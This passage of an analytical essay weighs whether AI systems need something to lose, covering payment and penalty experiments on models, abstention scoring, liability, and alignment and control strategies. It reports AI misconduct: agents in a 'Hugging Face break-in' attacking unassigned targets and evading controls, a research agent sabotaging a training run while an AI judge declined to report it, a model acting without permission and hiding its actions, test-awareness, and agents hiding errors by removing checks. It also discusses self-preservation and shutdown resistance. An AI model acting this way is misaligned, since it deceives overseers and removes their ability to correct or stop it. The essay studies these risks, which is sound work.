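This danger requires agents that copy themselves, whereas Christov-Moore and colleagues propose only agents that maintain themselves. A hospital robot that charges from a wall socket and gets its spare parts from a factory can't spread. But the researchers also have space missions and disaster sites in mind, where there may be no socket or technician nearby and engineers would want machines that could find their own power and make their own repairs. Hossaini's limits on harvesting energy could rule out even a solar-powered rover, whereas a ban on self-copying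 would allow the rover and still prevent the spread.

A machine that relies on people for power and parts is easier to stop. But it also does less to maintain itself, and self-maintenance is supposed to give a machine its built-in stakes.

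## Can people and institutions supply the cost of failure from outside?

A hospital may not want a robot with something of its own to lose, since such a robot might resist being switched off. The hospital could instead try to attach outside consequences to the robot's failures. Users can promise rewards or threaten penalties in a prompt, and developers can deduct points for errors during training. Courts, insurers and regulators can make a person or a company pay when the robot does harm.

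### Promising a model money

A social media post claimed that chatbots give better answers if the user offers a tip. This led to early tests such as *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), with promises of up to $1,000. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues tried paying 23 newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Each model tried each task 20 times under each set of instructions.

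Models got 68.1% of the answers right when told there was no payment, and 68.6% when told they would earn $0.50 per correct answer. Telling them that they were human participants made no difference either. With 3,680 attempts under each set of instructions, an average gain of three points or more would probably have shown up.

The models had room to improve, since they solved only a quarter of the Sudokus. But Belotti and colleagues capped each response at 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), including reasoning, so no model could do much extra work for the money. Their conclusion that language models have no effort to adjust, because each query sets off a fixed process, goes too far. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), OpenAI's small model GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at greater length when the prompt rewarded caution than when it rewarded confident, concise answers. At the highest reasoning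 setting it also solved 19 of 24 problems instead of 16, though a difference that small could be luck.

The promise of $0.50 was also empty, because nobody paid and the models had no use for money. It might have fooled a person, but only because people already want money. Both sides can therefore accept the result. A stakes theorist would say an offer can't motivate something that wants nothing, and a defender of the capability view would say the models were already doing as well as they could.

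### Why models guess

Penalties for wrong answers look more promising than tips, because language models often guess when the right response is "I don't know." In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues base part of their explanation on the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

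Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One leaves the other 30 blank and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 of the 30 right, and scores 76. A company that wants to top the rankings will prefer the one that guesses.

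Kalai and colleagues propose a different scoring rule, which the instructions for each question would state openly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above 0 only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 preprint mistakenly prints 2). When a model is 80% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so it should abstain. Under this rule the cautious model in the earlier example still scores 70, while the guesser scores 76 − 24 × 3, or 4.

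### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A model could in principle follow this rule as soon as it reads it, without further training. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling models they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100 points, answering is worthwhile only if the model is at least 99% sure. The models kept answering nearly everything, even on a benchmark of very hard questions where they were mostly wrong.

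The models' stated confidence was often low enough to justify abstaining. For example, GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 51% on the hard questions when the penalty was 10 or more, but answering at those penalties is worthwhile only with a confidence of at least 91%. Its decisions matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time. When Wang and colleagues used the scoring rule to discard answers whose stated confidence was too low, all ten models lost fewer points. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

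Moon (2026) found in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the wording of a prompt can matter far more than the size of the penalty. He tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. When he added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. A hospital whose robot declined nine questions in ten might think the robot was weighing the risk when it was only responding to the added line.

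Moon then told the models how likely a particular answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly, they scored 0.037. Some larger models did better. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on a smaller version of this test, but its decisions about its own answers hardly changed with the threshold.

Frontier models respond more to stated penalties than these models do, but still not enough. In a later study summarised by Moon, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored worse than if they had never answered.

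### Putting the penalty into training

Developers can also train a model to follow the rule. Moon tried this with OLMo 3 7B, using examples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to at least 93%. The model had learned to abstain in response to certain prompts without learning when abstaining is the better choice.

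Training on four thresholds instead of two made the model adjust its answers to the threshold more sensibly, although the request for a short reply still undid its caution. The original training also worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. At a threshold it hadn't practised, that model did better than it would have by never answering. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models each trained for one fixed penalty outperformed an external filter when penalties were high. So training can make a model more careful about a particular penalty, but training one to adjust to whatever penalty it is given is harder.

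The arithmetic suggests that a model trained in this way has only a better description of its task, not a stake in its answers. Moon's prompts use a version of the rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, each score is the original one multiplied by 0.25, plus 0.75. The model never loses points under this version, but the best policy is the same, because it depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than abstaining, relative to how much better a correct answer is.

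Once training ends, a wrong dose usually brings the robot no penalty, whereas a nurse's licence is at risk every night she works. She can also lose it over a mistake that nobody thought to list, while a training penalty covers only errors that the scoring detects. This advantage is limited, because a licensing board can't punish mistakes it doesn't notice either.

Kalai and colleagues observe that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty from hard experience outside school, whereas models are always taking an exam. If a better exam can teach models to admit uncertainty, they can learn it without having anything to lose. Moon's results suggest that what they learn may not carry over to a prompt with different wording.

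### Where the consequences land

Nathan DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) that when an AI agent causes harm, the consequences fall on people and institutions, not on the component that chose the action. Engineers may retrain the model or shut it down, but in his view this does not amount to accountability, because the model has no career or professional standing to protect.

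He describes an agent whose job is to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It could get the program to finish by loosening a tolerance or removing a diagnostic check, which would hide the error that made the program fail. A scientist considering the same shortcut knows that it may damage her career, and this affects her decision. The agent may predict that the shortcut will hide a problem, but it would not bear the consequences.

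DeBardeleben separates four mechanisms that people tend to treat as solutions to the same problem. The examples from the ward are added here.

| Mechanism | What it acts on | Example on the ward | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model's behaviour | Training teaches the robot to question an implausible dose | The robot still has nothing to lose |
| Accountability | The person who acts | The nurse may lose her licence | It does not transfer to the robot |
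| Liability | The company that makes or uses the system | The hospital pays a patient's family | It affects the robot only through the hospital's choices |
| Structural trust | The way people set the system up | A pharmacist must approve any unusual dose | It does not make the robot responsible |

One could object that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either; we regulate the manufacturer and the airline, and flying is safe. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but he points out that deciding who pays after a failure doesn't prevent it. The company has to turn its liability into controls that work before the agent acts, such as narrow permissions, approval for sensitive steps and changes that staff can undo. He sees the Hugging Face break-in as a failure of the controls around the agent.

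His main proposal is that whatever proposes an action should not be its only reviewer. A second AI model may not be independent. In Anthropic simulations he describes, a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection. A useful reviewer needs different information, a different task or a different design from the system it reviews.

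DeBardeleben doesn't measure how much accountability improves human conduct, and he admits that its pressure is often weak. The Waymo record also shows that a component with nothing to lose can outperform people with a great deal at stake. The asymmetry is real, but a hospital can't tell from it alone whether the nurse or the robot is the greater risk. Fear of consequences won't stop the robot, so the hospital needs another safeguard that will.

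### When a company has too little to lose

Liability gives a company too little reason to take precautions when the harm it could cause exceeds what it is worth. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. Society gains from it, because it prevents an expected loss of $100 million (1% of $10 billion). But a company worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it an expected $10 million, and skipping it leaves the company $40 million better off on average. The company would need at least $5 billion at risk for the precaution to cover its cost.

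Even a company that could pay for the whole disaster may have too little reason to prevent it. If victims can prove who was responsible only half the time, a company with $10 billion expects the precaution to save it $50 million, which just covers its cost.

Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the law requires the company to insure against the full $10 billion and the premium matches the risk, the company pays $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it, so spending $50 million on the precaution saves $100 million in premiums. But if insurers will cover only $2 billion, the precaution saves $20 million in premiums and about $10 million of the company's own expected losses, which is less than the $50 million it costs.

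The insurer also has to know whether the company took the precaution. Motor insurers can learn from millions of crashes, but nobody has a comparable record of disasters caused by AI. An audit can supply some of the missing information by checking the precaution directly. This works only if the auditor understands the system and doesn't depend on the company for its next contract.

Regulators can impose a fine set in advance without waiting for a disaster. In the example, the company saves $40 million by skipping the precaution, so if inspectors catch it half the time, the fine has to exceed $80 million to deter this. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed fines on makers of general-purpose AI models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of $2 billion, 3% is $60 million, which is too little here, though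 3% would be enough for a company with twice the turnover. A fine also helps only if regulators can say beforehand what the precaution should be, which is hardest for failures nobody has foreseen.

### Giving AI agents assets or legal standing

The law could also hold the AI agent itself responsible. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues mention proposals to give agents legal personhood together with compulsory insurance. They themselves recommend that at least one human entity (a person, company or other legal body) be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. Otherwise, they argue, developers, operators and users can blame one another, since each could often have prevented the harm.

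Suppose a care robot has its own $1 million account, from which a court can compensate patients. Unless training has made the robot value the money, the account may help patients but doesn't deter the robot. If the robot does value the money, it has a reason to be careful, but also a reason to hide its mistakes and to acquire more money than it needs. DeBardeleben raises a similar worry about self-preservation, which he thinks could lead a system to conceal defects to keep its authority.

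Legal standing for the robot could also give the people in charge less reason to prevent harm. If the robot is a separate legal person and the hospital owes nothing beyond the robot's $1 million, a precaution that cuts the chance of a disaster by one percentage point is worth only $10,000 to the hospital. Compulsory insurance would solve this only if it covered the full harm, and the law could require the hospital to buy it without making the robot a legal person.

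Punishing a robot also differs from punishing a nurse because robots that run the same software share its flaws, as robotaxis do. A hospital can dismiss one careless nurse and keep the rest. But if it takes away the account or licence of one robot in a fleet of 100, the other 99 remain just as likely to fail, so it has to correct or withdraw the whole fleet. That is more disruptive than dismissing one nurse, but one successful correction improves every robot.

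### Whether stakes only draw out ability

One objection to all three channels is that "skin in the game" only gets people to use abilities they already have. A bonus may persuade a tired surgeon to concentrate, but it won't enable someone without surgical training to remove an appendix. If AI systems fail because they lack an ability, attaching penalties to their failures can't help. The objection applies differently to failures of effort, honesty or restraint.

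This is mostly right about effort. People hold back because work is tiring and they would rather do something else, and no one has shown that models hold back for such reasons. Where a model can do more work on a problem, a developer can raise its reasoning setting instead of offering it a reward. But over months, stakes also help people *acquire* ability, since a nurse who fears failing an exam will study for it. Developers decide what an AI system practises, so how much it learns depends on their stakes rather than its own.

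The objection holds only partly for honesty. Wang and colleagues' models could tell to some extent when they were likely to be wrong, but didn't use this ability when deciding whether to answer. Incentives get people to use this kind of ability. Words didn't get the models to use it, though a simple rule applied from outside did better. However, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a scoring rule gives a model an incentive without ensuring that it knows its chance of being right. In Moon's tests, an outside filter set up with one collection of questions did worse than giving no answers when it was applied to another collection at a threshold of 0.75.

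The objection largely doesn't apply to restraint, which depends on what a capable system chooses to do. An agent that can break into a company's computers needs no extra skill to leave them alone, beyond understanding where its permission ends. The threat of prison deters people who are able to steal, and it matters more the better they are at stealing. That threat doesn't deter present AI systems, so their restraint has to come from training or from limits that people enforce.

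### How societies restrain people

Human beings have bodies, reputations and families to lose, and societies still don't rely on that to keep them safe. Baldi and Segerie, in *The Parallels Between Natural and Artificial Intelligence Safety*, begin from the observation that natural intelligence is dangerous too, having produced wars, genocides and weapons of mass destruction. They describe several layers of protection that evolution and societies have built up, and match each with a counterpart in AI:

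- inborn empathy and aversion to harming others, with designs that are safer from the start
- the example and discipline of parents, with training on human feedback
- short moral codes such as the Ten Commandments, with written principles for a model
- people keeping an eye on one another, with AI systems that monitor other AI systems
- the expectation that people explain themselves, with methods for interpreting what a model is doing
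- detailed laws, with laws written for AI
- police and prisons, with monitoring, confinement and off switches

Baldi and Segerie acknowledge that neither nature nor upbringing has entirely solved the problem for people. They also mention differences that limit the comparison. People learn skills and values together over about two decades, whereas developers train a model first and align it afterwards, all in about a year. Developers can also copy a model exactly. The paper doesn't estimate how much each layer contributes, so we can't tell from it which layers AI could do without.

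The list does suggest that deterrence is only part of what keeps people safe from one another. Empathy and upbringing reduce the wish to do harm, and a watchful colleague can step in before harm occurs. Prison deters people who might commit a crime and physically stops those inside from committing another. A locked door can also stop a robot, provided the robot can't open it.

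## What does each view imply for alignment strategy?

AI companies and governments face a larger version of the choice a hospital with a limited budget may have to make between a better robot, a stronger lock and a pharmacist who checks the robot's doses. Knowing whether natural and artificial intelligence differ in degree or in kind would not settle that choice, because people who agree on the answer still recommend very different things.

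Some who see a difference of degree would keep scaling and training AI systems until they are safe. Others expect capability to grow faster than people's control over a system's goals, so they want slower progress. Those who see a difference in kind are even more divided. Christov-Moore and colleagues would build vulnerability into the machine, while DeBardeleben would rely on accountable people and controls around the machine. Heylighen thinks a system with no drives of its own poses little threat. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would build AI without goals because he thinks highly capable systems with goals are dangerous.

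They disagree partly because a machine with nothing to lose may lack either a restraint against doing harm or a motive for it. It lacks the restraint if fear of the consequences is what stops capable agents from doing harm, and the motive if large-scale harm requires a will to survive or dominate. Similarly, if the gap is one of degree, good goals may or may not arrive along with greater skill.

### Train until safe, or slow down

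AI models sometimes do what they were told not to do because they lack a skill. For example, an agent told at nine o'clock to leave the patient records alone may open them at noon because it has lost track of the instruction, and a better memory fixes that. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs of work, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer.

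But further training can make a model worse. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back, was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to proceed without permission. OpenAI hopes to build later models by giving the same base model more reinforcement learning. The capability view implies this strategy, which is reasonable as long as the company keeps withholding the models that fail.

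In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues for slower AI progress, although he runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. His first reason is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so their capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand and control them. His second is the Hugging Face break-in. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the break-in but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

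Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for better operations, alignment, testing and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model.

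Whether this works depends on what slows down. Suppose developers need 12 months to build a dangerous system and 18 to learn how to control it. If they cut the speed of capability research by a third, the system arrives in 18 months, when the controls are ready. But if safety research slows by a third too, perhaps because it needs the newest models, the controls take 27 months and the gap grows from 6 months to 9. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers make this a real concern, since capable models can now do some of the safety work. But a company can protect that work. When OpenAI paused many of its Astra workloads in August, it gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems.

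### Whether a system without drives is an ordinary risk

Heylighen calls language models allotelic, meaning that their goals come from someone else, in this case the user who writes the prompt. He therefore thinks alignment work should help models apply the values they have learned, rather than guard against a machine that turns on people. He doubts that designers could write those values as a formula, because even an ordinary purchase can involve two dozen criteria that nobody knows how to weigh. He cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that reaching a goal means keeping many connected variables within limits, not maximising one. For the care robot, this would mean keeping patients comfortable, awake and fed at the same time, so it could not sedate them all.

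That is good advice, but it doesn't show that a system without drives is harmless. Amodei describes the agents in the Hugging Face break-in as sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. An agent with no stake in its own survival loses nothing by doing this, so the lack of a survival drive removes a reason to hold back as well as a motive for harm.

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao denies that AI needs a special alignment strategy. He accepts that an AI system may misread X-rays or that a bad software update may cause pile-ups, and he groups such risks with collapsing bridges and chemical pollution. But he rejects the fear of a superintelligence with intentions of its own. He thinks talk of such intentions makes sense only if there is something it is like to be the machine, so that it has a coherent experience of the world. A machine could begin to have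 this if it were situated, with a location and a boundary, and embodied, which for Rao includes caring about the matter inside that boundary. He contrasts the real world that a child experiences with the internet, which he calls a junk heap of recorded sensations, and concludes that there is nothing it is like to be GPT-3, an early language model.

Rao concedes that a machine with richer, more world-like training might eventually pose a distinct alignment problem, though he thinks this about as likely as the existence of ghosts. In a reply to readers he went further, arguing that even this machine would be a normal engineering problem, more like a shark or the virus that causes Covid-19. Acting in the world, he argues, is difficult in ways that extra computation doesn't remove, so a machine with 100 times our computing power would not be 100 times as effective. His argument leaves the people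 he criticises with a dilemma, because a machine outside the world has no intentions to fear, while one inside it is limited by the world as any animal is.

The Hugging Face agents are a problem for the claim about machines outside the world. They had no bodies, and nobody has shown that they had experiences, but they attacked targets nobody had assigned them. Rao could call this an ordinary software failure, but the danger would be much the same. Ordinary risks can also be severe, as with a virus that has killed millions of people.

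The engineering would also have to be modelled on computer security, where designers assume an opponent, rather than on bridge building. Engineers often protect people with several barriers. If three barriers fail independently, each once in 100 times, only one accident in a million gets past all three. But an agent can keep trying. If each attempt on a barrier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and an agent that learns from its failures will do better. An agent might also behave differently during an inspection, which a steel beam can't do. GPT-6.2 Astra showed signs of recognising when it was being tested.

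Rao's claim about the limits of computation is more believable for robots than for software. Robots improve slowly and still need hours of practice to learn new skills, but hacking skill rose sharply from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. An agent also doesn't need a body to do a great deal of damage in the real world, for example on a hospital's computer network.

### Keeping goals out

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict things without trying to achieve anything. Its world model produces theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts work with probabilities, so the system can consider several theories instead of relying on one. People could use it for scientific research, or as a guardrail that checks what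 other AI agents propose to do.

As a guardrail, it would estimate the risk of an action by averaging over its theories:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose the care robot proposes a patient's usual dose. The guardrail assigns a 95% probability to the theory that his kidneys are healthy, in which case the dose has a 0.1% chance of harming him. It assigns 5% to the theory that they are failing, in which case the chance is 40%. The combined risk is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 2.1%. If the hospital's limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the dose. A checker that used only the most likely theory would calculate a risk of 0.1% and allow the dose.

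Bengio and colleagues expect that more computing power would make these estimates more accurate, so the system would become safer as it became more capable. The capability view could therefore be right for a system that only predicts.

One objection is that users will turn the predictor into an agent. A user can ask which action is most likely to empty the robot's tray by six o'clock, have the robot carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The predictor still has no goal, but the combined system of user, predictor and robot does, and that goal may be the wrong one. The user could have the guardrail check every step, but can skip this when in a hurry. Companies also have a commercial reason to turn predictors into agents, because customers pay for finished work and would have to carry out a predictor's advice themselves. Scientist AI would therefore need outside rules, such as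 a legal requirement that every powerful agent have a guardrail.

Predictions can also change what they predict. If the system forecasts that a patient will get worse, staff may move her to a noisier ward, where she sleeps badly and does get worse. Training that rewards accuracy could then favour self-fulfilling predictions. Developers can reduce this by asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

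Neither difficulty rules out the guardrail, which could be the kind of independent reviewer DeBardeleben wanted. A predictor with no preference about the outcome would be less likely to take sides, provided training really produced one.

### The strategies compared

The entries below are inferences from each argument, not published programmes.

| Strategy | What it would fund first | Authority for an agent today | Finding that would count against it | Cost if its premise is false |
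|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale and train | Larger models and training against known failures | As much as its test results justify | More capable models keep breaking rules despite such training | Very capable systems with the wrong goals |
| Slow down | Alignment research and outside evaluation | Little, and under close watch | Control of goals keeps pace with capability at full speed | Later cures and other benefits, and perhaps a lost lead over rivals |
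| Build stakes in | Simulations and robots that damage can impair | None outside experiments | Vulnerable agents help others only when designers write that into the reward | Machines that resist shutdown and are no safer |
| Supply stakes from outside | Audits, insurance and approval systems | Only what people can check and undo | Companies with more to lose have just as many serious failures | Expense, delay and misplaced confidence |
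| Rely on the absence of drives | Ordinary engineering and better use of learned values | The same as for other software with similar failure rates | Agents without drives evade controls to finish a task | Too little protection against agents that seek ways round it |
| Keep goals out | Predictors and guardrails | None, because the system only advises or blocks | Predictors acquire goals in training | Years without useful agents, while others build them anyway |

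There is already partial evidence for two of these findings. The Hugging Face agents evaded controls without any known drive to survive, and Yoshida and Man's vulnerable agents rarely shared food until the researchers coupled their rewards. Neither result is decisive, because the first is a single incident that may reflect poor safeguards and the second comes from very simple agents.

The harms in the last column are unequal. A needless delay does serious harm and can lead to deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But people can end a delay, whereas they may be unable to regain control of an AI system once they lose it. Suppose a disaster is 100 times as bad as a delay. If the delay is certain to prevent the disaster, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. If it would prevent only one disaster in ten, the chance has to be above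 10%. The case for slowing down therefore depends on how much each month of delay reduces the risk, as well as on how likely the disaster is.

### What the companies are doing

In practice, the leading companies combine approaches from several rows of the table. In late September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers work towards safety cases for training frontier models, a practice it had previously lacked. Waymo already uses a safety case for its software, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. It makes sense to extend safety cases to training because the Hugging Face agents did their damage before their release.

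The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts of OpenAI's proposal. For alignment, developers would clean up their training data and penalise models that exploit flaws in a test. For containment, they would have models from unfinished training runs attack the sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train, so that engineers could find and close the gaps. For monitoring, they would keep tamper-proof records and install alarms that pause a run automatically. Only the alignment part relies on training to make models safe, while the other two protect people if that training fails.

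OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a model could pass through training safely and still do harm once employees or customers use it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, partly fills that gap. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. It relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system controls as a model gains wider access. It explains that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It also thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. So a company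 that profits from capability is not relying on the capability view alone, though this is based on the company's own description of its safeguards.

A company that writes and approves its own safety case has the weakness DeBardeleben identified, since whoever proposes an action also reviews it. To address this, Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators, such as METR, with the same continuing access as employees. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic has begun embedding evaluators, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that the companies are not giving evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

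Both companies also want governments to impose requirements. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, commits OpenAI to seeking mandatory national safety rules based on capability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but that liability alone won't ensure safety.

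Anthropic's speed limit is modest so far. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that self-improvement would take six more generations of models to reach the critical point, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks. To gain even one of the extra years Amodei hopes for, Anthropic would need 26 such waits, and more if researchers made progress with older models in the meantime. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step, and The Straits Times'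 *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow longer.

Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out. This is a serious gap, because a promise to stop means little unless the company says in advance which test result or incident would make it stop. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form by early 2027 could set such a threshold for all three.

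### Where the strategies agree and where they conflict

Some measures are worthwhile whichever view is right. Tamper-proof records of an agent's actions give trainers examples to learn from and courts evidence of who was at fault. They would also show researchers whether a machine with built-in stakes behaved more carefully. Narrow permissions, independent checks before dangerous steps, and actions that staff can undo all limit the harm, whether a robot is clumsy or has the wrong goal. Someone like Rao could support all of these as ordinary engineering, though he would probably spend less on them.

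Other measures interfere with each other. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning shows a plan to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and people would lose a useful warning. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders, which gives up one way of training the model to keep a way of monitoring it.

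Slowing AI progress can also conflict with learning from experience. Waymo's cars became reliable by driving millions of miles on the road, and Goldberg expects robots to gather the data they need while working. A general ban on new systems would prevent this. Amodei's waiting period restricts the use of a new model in AI research, so robots could still practise on hospital wards.

The conflict between persistence and control is harder to avoid. Christov-Moore and colleagues want a machine that works to keep itself going, which would give it a reason to resist being stopped, reset or scrapped. Every other strategy depends on people being able to do all three.

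Designers might try to give a robot a stake in avoiding damage but not in avoiding shutdown. It would keep away from the stairs and look after its battery, but be indifferent to a nurse switching it off. Scrapping is a harder case, because Christov-Moore and colleagues would count it as a terminal state, which their robot is supposed to avoid. Making an exception for scrapping would remove part of what was meant to make the robot careful, but without one the hospital may have trouble withdrawing a dangerous robot.

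Until experiments show that a built-in drive to persist makes machines safer, machines with that drive are best kept in isolated simulations or laboratories, and hospital wards should use robots that staff can easily switch off. A hospital can always add the drive later, but a robot that already has it may resist its removal.
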